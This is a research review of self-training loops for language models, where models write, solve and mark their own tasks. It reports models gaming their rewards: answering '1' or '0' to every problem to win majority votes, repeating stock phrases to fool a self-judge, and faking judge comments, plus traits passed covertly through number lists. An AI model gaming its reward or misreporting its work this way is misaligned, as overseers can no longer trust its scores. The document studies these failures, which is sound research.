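Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it misses differently worded questions that need the same equations, such as a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits and one about vehicles and wheels. The penalty also covers only the current batch, so a question type can return in the next iteration without being penalized. The researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each new R-Zero question was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% during training, even as the repetition penalty fell.

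Their method first has a coding model translate each question into a short Python program for solving it, with generic variables in place of the chickens. An embedding model then compares the programs. A memory keeps the embeddings of past questions, and the proposer pays a penalty for resembling them:

penalty = ½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

A negative bracket counts as zero. If the most similar past question scores 0.9 and the average over the whole memory is 0.35, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. This version of the uncertainty reward never exceeds 0.5, so this penalty would halve the reward even for a question of ideal difficulty. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set.

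With these changes, the 4B model improved in all five iterations and reached 52.6 in mathematics. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in the third iteration and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, close to its starting score. The gap was smaller at 8B, where R-Diverse scored 56.5 and R-Zero scored 53.1. Removing the memory lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1. The share of repeated questions fell, but only from 59% to 53%.

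The proposer and solver in R-Diverse still start from one checkpoint, and the labels still come from majority votes, so neither feature makes a decline within five iterations inevitable. The loop isn't fully closed, because two outside models measure similarity, but they never supply an answer. How badly an unprotected loop declines seems to depend on the implementation. Li and colleagues saw R-Zero lose nearly all its gains at 4B, whereas Dineen and colleagues' unmasked 4B solver was still eight points above its starting score after the same number of iterations.

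### When a program checks the problems

Absolute Zero, in which one model proposes and solves programming puzzles and Python checks them, encourages variety in a different way. It uses three types of task, each giving the solver two of a program, its input and its output and asking for the third. The proposer also sees some of its own past tasks and has to write something different. If the solver sometimes gets a task right, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9. R-Zero has no answer key, so it can't safely give such a high reward when the solver's answers rarely agree, because the question may simply have no clear answer.

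Zhao and colleagues report gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But an outside check doesn't guarantee a better score on every subject. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.4 in mathematics after training with Absolute Zero, slightly below its score with R-Zero. That may be because Absolute Zero trains models on programs, while R-Zero trains them on mathematics.

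Python is used in such a loop both to select tasks for training and to check the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two uses. Its gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward is set independently of the gate, and depends either on Python's output or on how many of the solver's other answers agree with the one being scored. The table shows how often the solver correctly predicted a program's output after training. Before training, it did so about 14% of the time.

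| What earns the solver its reward | With the gate | Without the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching Python's output | 71% | under 1% |
| Agreeing with its own other answers | 67% | under 1% |

A single model plays both roles in every cell, so using the same model can't explain the difference between the columns. With the gate, the solver learned almost as much from agreement with itself as from the true outputs. Without it, the training pool filled with programs whose output depends on things like random ordering, and the run failed even with a correct grader.

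Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language where every program has exactly one output. Without the gate, solvers trained on true outputs stayed close to their starting accuracy, but solvers trained on agreement among their own answers still got worse. Ambiguous tasks and solvers whose answers agree with each other but are wrong are therefore separate problems, and a gate can prevent both.

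When the gate let through 5% of the tasks it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's self-agreement and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy held up until the gate let through a much larger share, so a developer watching only test scores would have noticed the problem late, as with the narrowing of questions.

Several newer systems keep a check of this kind. In *CompassPlay* (2026), Python or the proof checker Lean marks the answers. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses mathematical optimisation software to verify problems the model writes, and *Explorer-Zero* (2026) discards tasks whose completion it can't verify. *Dr. Zero* (2026) starts both roles from one base model but relies on an external search environment.

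A code interpreter can't check open-ended tasks. In *SCOPE* (2026), the proposer, the solver and a fixed judge all start from the same base model. The proposer writes tasks about documents it is given, and the judge screens them for quality. Without this screening, the proposer drifted into writing generic tasks unrelated to the documents. So a copy of the model can do some of the checking, at least when it has an outside text to compare the task with.

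### A judge that keeps learning

J-Zero had the longest run of improvement. It trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, so it can work on tasks without a single right answer. The proposer gets more reward when the judge scores the solver's answers low, and the solver gets more when the scores are high. To keep the judge from reinforcing its own biases, Chu and colleagues train it on pairs of answers where they assume in advance which one is better.

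In a role-asymmetry pair, the solver and the proposer answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has trained to answer. In a subtask-amplification pair, the proposer splits the task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer to the whole task. The judge J then trains on a loss of the same form as DPO's, using its own scores for the two answers:

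loss = −log σ( J(better) − J(worse) )

The assumed order of the answers in each pair is often wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare them. In the first iteration, it preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 87.9% of the time, but the combined answer to the direct one only 21.1% of the time. If each task supplied one pair of each kind, only about 55% of the judge's first training pairs would have been in the right order. As the tasks got harder, Opus's preference for the solver's answer fell to about 66%. Combined answers won most comparisons from the fourth iteration and eventually won 70% to 80%.

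J-Zero improved through all ten iterations that Chu and colleagues ran. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. In the same tests, R-Zero peaked at the second iteration, as did *G-Zero* (2026), a related method that builds preference pairs from the proposer's hints.

Most of the improvement that Chu and colleagues report didn't require the judge to learn. A version with a frozen judge achieved 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones. It kept pace for three iterations and then levelled off, and Chu and colleagues credit the adapting judge with the sustained improvement.

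That frozen judge came from a different base model than the solver. The proposer and solver start from Alibaba's Qwen3, while the judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that another team had built on Meta's Llama. The judge therefore brings in preferences learned outside the loop, even though the method uses no outside data after that. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that one base model could fill all three roles in future work. J-Zero shows that a proposer and solver from one checkpoint can keep improving for ten iterations with an unrelated judge. It is unknown whether they could do so with a judge from the same base model.

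### Replacing the proposer

None of the experiments that measured narrowing replaced the proposer with an unrelated model while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much of the narrowing comes from the proposer and solver being copies of one model.

Freezing the proposer stops it from narrowing further, but its tasks may then become too easy for the solver. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching, a solver facing a frozen proposer soon succeeded about 90% of the time and began to overfit. The tasks have to get harder as the solver improves, though this may not require training a proposer. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) repeatedly alters a pool of tasks and tends to keep the changes that make them harder for the current solver. It was competitive with R-Zero and took less than half the time.

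Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels*, did replace the proposer. They argue that a proposer with the same knowledge as the solver may stick to familiar topics. Their solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, learned to answer questions by searching documents, and an automatic procedure checked that the documents supported each question. The table gives the solver's average score on seven benchmarks after training with different proposers.

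| Proposer | Relation to the solver | Solver's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no training) | | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Same checkpoint | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuned from that checkpoint | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Smaller model, same generation | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Smaller model, same generation | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Newer generation | 36.9 |

Scores did not rise as the proposer became less closely related to the solver, which suggests that sameness is not the main problem. The best proposer was a fine-tuned version of the solver's own checkpoint, and an unrelated set of weights, the 3B base model, did no better than an exact copy. Skill at writing questions seems to matter more, since Luo and colleagues found that newer and instruction-tuned proposers wrote more valid questions early in training. Dineen and colleagues also found little benefit from using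 a different model as the proposer. Replacing a copy of the 4B solver with an 8B proposer raised the solver's score only from 38.3 to 38.8.

However, these proposers are all Qwen models and probably share much of their training data. Luo and colleagues also used a Llama proposer, but only with a Llama solver. Their loop also had an outside check on every question, which might hide a weakness that would appear in a loop like R-Zero. Solver scores alone also don't measure whether a different proposer produced a wider range of questions.

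Adding a second model may not be enough to keep results diverse. In *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026), which studied a different kind of loop, language models searched for better molecules by proposing candidates over many rounds. When two different models proposed candidates together, the search still ended with molecules concentrated around a few underlying structures.

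## Experiments in which a model marks its own answers

In the previous section's loops, both the questions and the marking could go wrong. In most of the experiments below, people supplied the questions and the model only marked its own answers, either by taking a vote among them or by acting as a judge.

### What a vote rewards

Suppose a model answers a question 20 times. Eight samples give the same wrong answer, seven give the right one, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. Under a majority-vote reward, the eight matching wrong samples each get 1, even though they are less than half the total, and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so GRPO gives those eight samples an advantage of +1.22 and the other twelve, including the seven right ones, an advantage of −0.82.

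If the model's own marking rewards the wrong answer, and each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer against every other answer by 1.2, the wrong answer makes up 80% of samples after ten updates and the right one 11%. If an answer key set the rewards instead, ten updates would bring the right answer to 77%.

At first, the right answer would still win a little over a third of 32-sample votes through sampling luck. But once the wrong answer reaches 50%, the right one wins only about 9% of votes. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger samples made training steadier on one set of competition problems. On a harder set, where nearly every vote was wrong, the share of samples that agreed rose towards 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

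The overall accuracy of the rewards can hide this problem. *TRUER* (2026) reports an audit of one majority-vote run in which 82% of the marking errors near the end were rewards for wrong answers. A vote makes marking errors only when the most common answer is wrong. It then rewards that answer and gives nothing to the right ones. So on those questions, the rewarded wrong answers outnumbered the right answers by more than four to one, compared with 40 to 35 in the example. Most rewards were still accurate, partly because wrong answers outside the largest group correctly earned nothing.

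### Early gains, then one answer to everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, using majority votes among the model's own answers. Accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at about double its starting level. On two of the training sets, the gain matched that from training with an answer key. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the answer-key run kept improving. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

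The majority-vote reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem, along with some random words. This earns the highest possible reward because the model's answers always agree with each other. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes on unrelated questions can largely cancel out, but a habit of answering 1 pushes the update in the same direction on every question.

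Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw a similar collapse on science questions. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while, then got worse after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving 0 as its final answer to every question and earning full reward. When asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but still gave 0 as its final answer.

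Wrong labels alone probably don't explain these collapses. In another test, Rahman and colleagues fixed the labels in advance and replaced some of them with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models training on mathematics or science kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, although Llama models got worse at 50%. Some models can evidently tolerate having many of their own mistakes as labels if the labels stay fixed. In majority-vote training, the labels change as the model changes, so a recurring mistake can produce labels that reinforce it.

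When Rahman and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on eight problems with an answer key, Llama's answers stayed more varied than Qwen's, but Llama improved less on new problems. Whether a model's reasoning supported its final answer predicted improvement better than variety did. Fine-tuning a Llama base model on worked reasoning beforehand let it benefit from majority votes, while fine-tuning on the solutions alone did not.

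### Remedies for the vote

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so holding out 1% of DAPO with known answers was enough to find a good stopping point. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented a collapse for at least three passes through the data. The model soon agreed with itself on about 90% of samples, so it had little reward left to gain by cheating. Shafayat and colleagues warn that a longer run might still collapse.

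In another experiment, all the labels came from majority votes by the original model, taken before any training. These labels contained the original model's mistakes, but training was much more stable and accuracy about matched the best achieved with the live vote.

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of separating the labels from the model's current answers. In the first, another model rewords each question, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other version. In the second, a slowly updated copy of the model provides the labels. After each step, the copy's weights move a fraction of the way towards the current model's weights. This fraction falls from 1% at the start of training to 0.01% by the end. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems,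 and AMC is a high-school competition.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 21.1% |
| Current model's vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Vote on the reworded question | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Slowly updated copy's vote | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| Answer key | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% |

With reworded questions, training was stable on an easier set of problems but still collapsed on DAPO. Rewording can expose an answer that depends on how the question is phrased, but a model that answers 0 to everything will answer 0 to both versions. The slow copy kept training stable on both sets. This copy started with the same weights as the model in training and followed it throughout, so a copy can supply usable labels. Collapse seems to come from how quickly the labels respond to the model's latest update.

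Another remedy, *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026), links samples that have matching answers, similar reasoning and high confidence, then rewards the most tightly linked group. The right answer with 35% of samples could then beat the wrong one with 40%. This should help when the wrong samples reached the same answer through different reasoning, but probably less when they share a misconception and so have similar reasoning too.

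Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Their method gives more reward when the model's probabilities favour its final answer throughout the reasoning. A final answer of 0 might therefore earn less reward if the calculation before it points to 68.4 grams. But those probabilities come from the model being trained, so they could shift to favour 0 from the start.

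### One model as writer and judge

A judge can mark work that has no single final answer to vote on. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 revised college application essays over five rounds, using scores and comments from a second copy of GPT-3.5. Although the experiment involved no training, the judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, whose scores fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 in both roles.

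In Pan and colleagues' experiments, having the same weights was not enough to produce the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. The writer and the judge also needed to see the same conversation history. Another GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suspected that the two relied on the same shortcuts because they were the same model, but they never paired two different models, so it is unclear whether having the same weights was necessary.

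### Higher marks without higher accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when this kind of judge controls the training. In each iteration, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions. The same model judged each answer without an answer key, and Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou checked the results on 1,319 test questions by exact match with the known answers, which neither the solver nor the judge saw.

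The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 during training, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Of the roughly 800 wrong answers in every 1,000, the judge accepted about 515 before training and about 720 afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou ran five iterations on a smaller set of questions, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy still didn't clearly improve.

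To test whether DPO itself had raised acceptance, Zhou kept the method and the data but based the reward on exact matches with the known answer instead of the judge's approval. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 0.14 in the same comparison and accuracy stayed flat, so the judge's reward caused the increase in acceptance.

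Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the solver answer without reasoning first, and even the perfect reward in this control barely helped. The model could have learned little in this setup, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence that self-judging can't teach a model anything.

### Why low accuracy makes the gap larger

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy has two parts:

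gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The judge overstates accuracy most when it accepts every answer, and the gap then equals 1 − accuracy. If 20% of the answers are right, the gap can be at most 80 percentage points. This bound follows from the definitions, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments are informative because they show how close training comes to the bound.

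| Setting | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B model, no reasoning | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| 8B model, no reasoning | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| 4B model, with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |

The gap was much smaller when the solver could reason, mostly because few of its answers were wrong. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The results with reasoning come from a single run on a modified version of GSM8K, but they suggest that reasoning mainly leaves the judge fewer wrong answers to accept and doesn't make the judge reliable.

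A loop is therefore most exposed on questions the model can rarely solve. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found a similar pattern with judges that could see a reference answer. Models learned to exploit these judges' flaws only on hard questions. A proposer that is rewarded more for harder questions would push a loop towards such questions.

The result doesn't occur in every run, even when accuracy is low. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge. Acceptance rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 0.24 in all five.

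### Would another judge notice?

If the solver had only learned the quirks of its own judge, a different model should reject the new wrong answers as often as the old ones. Zhou had several other models judge the 4B solver's answers from before and after training. Zhou also used a panel of one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma judge, which accepted an answer only if all three did. The last column, calculated from Zhou's figures, shows the drop in the share of wrong answers that each judge rejected.

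| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Fall in rejection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the solver's own model) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 17% |
| Panel of three families | 0.44 | 0.55 | 20% |

Every judge became easier to fool, including those not used in training. The whole panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and in 117 of these cases no member had accepted the model's answer before training.

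It is less clear how much a judge's relation to the solver matters. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 0.20 to 0.26 for the Qwen judges, 0.15 for Gemma and 0.09 for Llama. The larger rises for Qwen look like a family effect, although Gemma had less room to rise because it already accepted most wrong answers at the start. Gemma's rejection rate fell by a larger proportion than Qwen3-14B's, and only Llama's held up fairly well. These figures come from the least affected of three runs. Across all three, the panel's average acceptance rate rose from 0.44 to 0.65.

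Zhou also trained the Qwen solver with Llama as its judge. The gap after training was 0.40, compared with 0.61 when Qwen judged itself on the same small test set. Llama was also a stricter judge to begin with, so the improvement might not come from its belonging to a different model family.

### Why a larger panel may not help

Zhou argues that no panel of judges can avoid this problem if they all score how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 55% of wrong answers. If three judges' verdicts were unrelated, all three would accept about 17% of wrong answers (0.55³). But the judges tend to accept the same plausible ones, so all three accept 37%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.2³. If training makes nine-tenths of the wrong answers look plausible, all three accept 66%.

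In general, let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the chance that judge i accepts it. Then

panel's false-positive rate = average of q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s) ≥ product of the judges' separate false-positive rates

The argument assumes that all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility, s, that each is at least as likely to accept an answer when s is higher, and that their verdicts are otherwise independent. It covers any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can't turn acceptance into rejection, including majority voting and averaging. As training raises s, the panel's false-positive rate can't fall and will usually rise. When every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, the panel is almost certain to accept it too.

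The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which fails if one judge rejects answers that look right to the others, perhaps because that judge runs the code or solves the problem itself. Llama's smaller decline suggests that the judges may not all have responded to exactly the same features. A panel can still be useful even if the argument holds, since this one accepted far fewer wrong answers than the solver's own model did, though it was barely better than Llama alone (0.55 versus 0.57).

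Because the judges shared errors, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training, whereas three judges with the same individual false-positive rates but unrelated errors would all have accepted only 24%. After training, the figures were 55% and 47%. By then, the panel erred mostly because each judge individually accepted too many wrong answers.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward didn't change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which played no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

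Another approach is to train a second player to argue against the answer before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained against a single judge with no opponent learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge, or to declare the problem flawed. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed at its peak, although the difference was small.

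### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject anything doubtful didn't help much. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's, and to accept only a match. Although the judge could still see the solver's answer, the share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2% for Qwen3-4B and 3.5% for Llama.

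A judge that solves problems independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 0.07 here. The false-positive rate reported earlier, 0.719, is about ten times that limit, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were.

Zhou also used this kind of check as the training reward, with the solver's answer hidden from the judge. Over three runs, the check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

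These conditions were unusually favourable. The same model solved 93% of the problems when it was judging but only about 20% when it had to answer without reasoning, so the judge could easily catch the solver's mistakes. In most loops, the solver would be able to reason too, so more of its remaining mistakes would be ones the judge also makes.

The model gives the same wrong answer to the question from the start of this section 40% of the time, and the right answer 35% of the time. A copy that judges by first answering the question itself will accept that wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one only 35%. The wrong answer therefore still gets more reward on average, though the gap is much smaller than under a majority vote. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the judge accepts it every time. And if training also updates the judge, a model that answers 1 to everything would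 always pass its own check. Zhou's runs with this reward lasted only two iterations, too few to reveal a slow collapse like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw.

Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each programming task, then had a judge choose one. This involves no training but, like training against a judge, it favours programs the judge rates highly. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate grew from 0.20 with a single program to 0.59 with 16, while the success rate barely changed. Making this judge solve the task first increased the gap to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, solving the task first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

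The method also needs a final answer that the judge can match, which essays don't have. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to its marking criteria before reading the work, but leaves this for future research.

### A small share of known answers

Self-judging can improve accuracy when the model has room to learn. In Rentschler and Roberts (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Qwen3-4B-Base worked through GSM8K problems, writing out its reasoning, and the judge answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave "Yes". With the current model as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with an answer key. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about as well.

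When Rentschler and Roberts continued the self-judged run for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solver's reasoning turned into stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and it often repeated its final answer. Both made the judge more likely to mark an answer correct, whatever the problem.

Averaging the scores of four judges (the current model and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models) made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. In a separate test of single judges over a shorter run, accuracy peaked and then declined with a frozen SmolLM or Gemma judge, while self-judging was still working. Evidently, a judge can be easy to fool even if it is unrelated to the solver.

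Showing the judge some correct answers worked better. When 10% of the judging prompts included the correct answer, accuracy stayed stable through the long run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these prompts anchor the judge's standard for correctness, but they didn't test this explanation.

The logarithm may also help explain why so few answers were enough. A stock phrase that raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 0.6 to the reward. If the judge detects that the answer is wrong and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the reward drops by about 6.2. A few such penalties could offset many small gains from such phrases. A loop that gives only 0 or 1 for each answer wouldn't have this advantage and might need more known answers. GSM8K is also easy for this model, so 1% might not be enough on harder problems, where more of its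 answers are wrong.

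## Experiments that compare copies with different models

Most of the training runs described so far either kept the relationship between the models fixed or changed it along with something else. A few studies vary it more deliberately. In some, one model writes labels or text for another to learn from, and in others, one model only scores another's answers.

### Learning from a weaker model

Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. A weak supervisor of 1 to 3 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on the task, labelled new examples, and a student of 7 to 9 billion parameters learned from those labels. They paired each of four supervisors with each of three students and ran all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks.

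| Model | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The students ended up better than their supervisors, and they improved most on tasks where the two models' mistakes overlapped least, as measured by CAPA. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. Part of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, because a supervisor that is much better than its student also agrees with it less. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35. Similarity then accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement, down from 72% before the correction.

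Goel and colleagues also looked at the questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the student trained on correct labels missed. The student trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2% of these right, which they credit to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. Luck may explain some of this result, since two training runs of one model rarely miss exactly the same questions.

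No supervisor was a copy of its student, so the experiment doesn't test the case that matters most here. The trend suggests that a copy would be a poor source of new knowledge, but it provides little evidence about whether a copy would do damage.

### Mixed teams and copies trained apart

The same reasoning applies to debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A mixed team could do better than copies of one model because its members don't all know the same things, but it could also do better because one member is stronger.

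Suppose three copies are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes. Their majority vote is also right 70% of the time. Three different models with the same accuracy and unrelated mistakes would reach 78.4%. If one of those three were 80% accurate, the team would reach 82.6%. Anyone who compared only the copies with this stronger team would attribute the whole 12.6-point gain to variety, although a third of it came from the more accurate member.

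The team of copies and the team of different models also need equal amounts of computation. Three models that write and revise over several rounds produce far more text than one model answering once, so a fair test gives the copies as many answers and rounds as the different models. If the models differ in size, producing the same number of words still takes different amounts of computation.

*Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) avoids the problem of unequal strength by training copies of one base model separately, so that their reasoning stays diverse. The copies start out equally capable, so an advantage over identical copies can't come from adding a stronger model. It could still come from extra training, since several models are trained instead of one. R-Zero did worse when both roles shared one set of weights, which gives some support for training copies separately.

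### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them. This happens more easily when the student and teacher are copies of the same model than when they are unrelated models. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) with a trait such as a love of cats. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. Next, they train a student, which starts as the same model without the prompt, to imitate about 10,000 of the remaining replies. After training, the student names cats as its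 favourite animal more often than it did before.

The effect can be large. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model on 25,800 lists from a copy of itself that favoured cats. With the training method that produced the strongest effect, the trained model named the cat in 87% of its answers.

Part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted the first numbers in a biased teacher's lists, then built artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, a family of small research models, the artificial lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the real lists. In OLMo, another research family, the range was only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers must carry much of the signal there.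 A person reading the lists would be unlikely to notice either pattern.

### Why the same starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has moved only slightly away from them, one small training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's movement. This holds whatever the inputs are about.

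The argument takes three steps. Let d be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On a given input, the teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about

difference ≈ J d

To reduce the squared difference, the student takes a step of size η along the gradient:

student's step = η Jᵀ J d

Multiplying this step by d shows whether the two changes point the same way:

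student's step · d = η × |J d|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and whenever their outputs differ, the student moves partly in the same direction as that change.

For example, take a model with two weights whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose training has raised the teacher's w₁ by 0.1. On the input (1, 2), the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. With η = 0.5, the student's step is (0.05, 0.10), which moves its first weight halfway to the teacher's but also changes its second weight, which already matched. On the input (1, −2), the step is (0.05, −0.10). The average of the two steps is (0.05, 0), which changes only the first weight.

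If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs also reflects every other difference between the two models, and J differs too, so the proof gives no guarantee. Even for copies, the proof covers only one small training step and doesn't establish how much of the trait the student will acquire.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested the theorem's conditions on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs with no assigned purpose. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then recognised 54.3% of real digits without having trained on any, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

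When Chauhan and Shah trained the teacher with much larger steps, it still recognised 94.8% of digits, but the student's accuracy fell to 10.4%. The teacher's extra outputs carried almost as much information about the digits as before, but the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point for the student to use it. Averaging several teachers with different starting weights also destroyed the effect. Copies in a training loop might therefore lose this channel as they diverge during training, though the threshold in such a small network is weak evidence of when that would happen in a language model.

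### When the base models differ

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the number experiments, because a teacher that only receives a prompt has exactly the same weights as the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for that case. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, called a steering vector. The shift makes the model more likely to mention cats and, as a side effect, changes which numbers it picks. Training on those numbers gives the student a similar vector, and with it the preference for cats.

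The side effects on numbers differ between models. When Blank and colleagues steered a model with its own vector for a trait, the model became better at predicting its own biased number lists. Steering an OLMo model with its vector for the same trait made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

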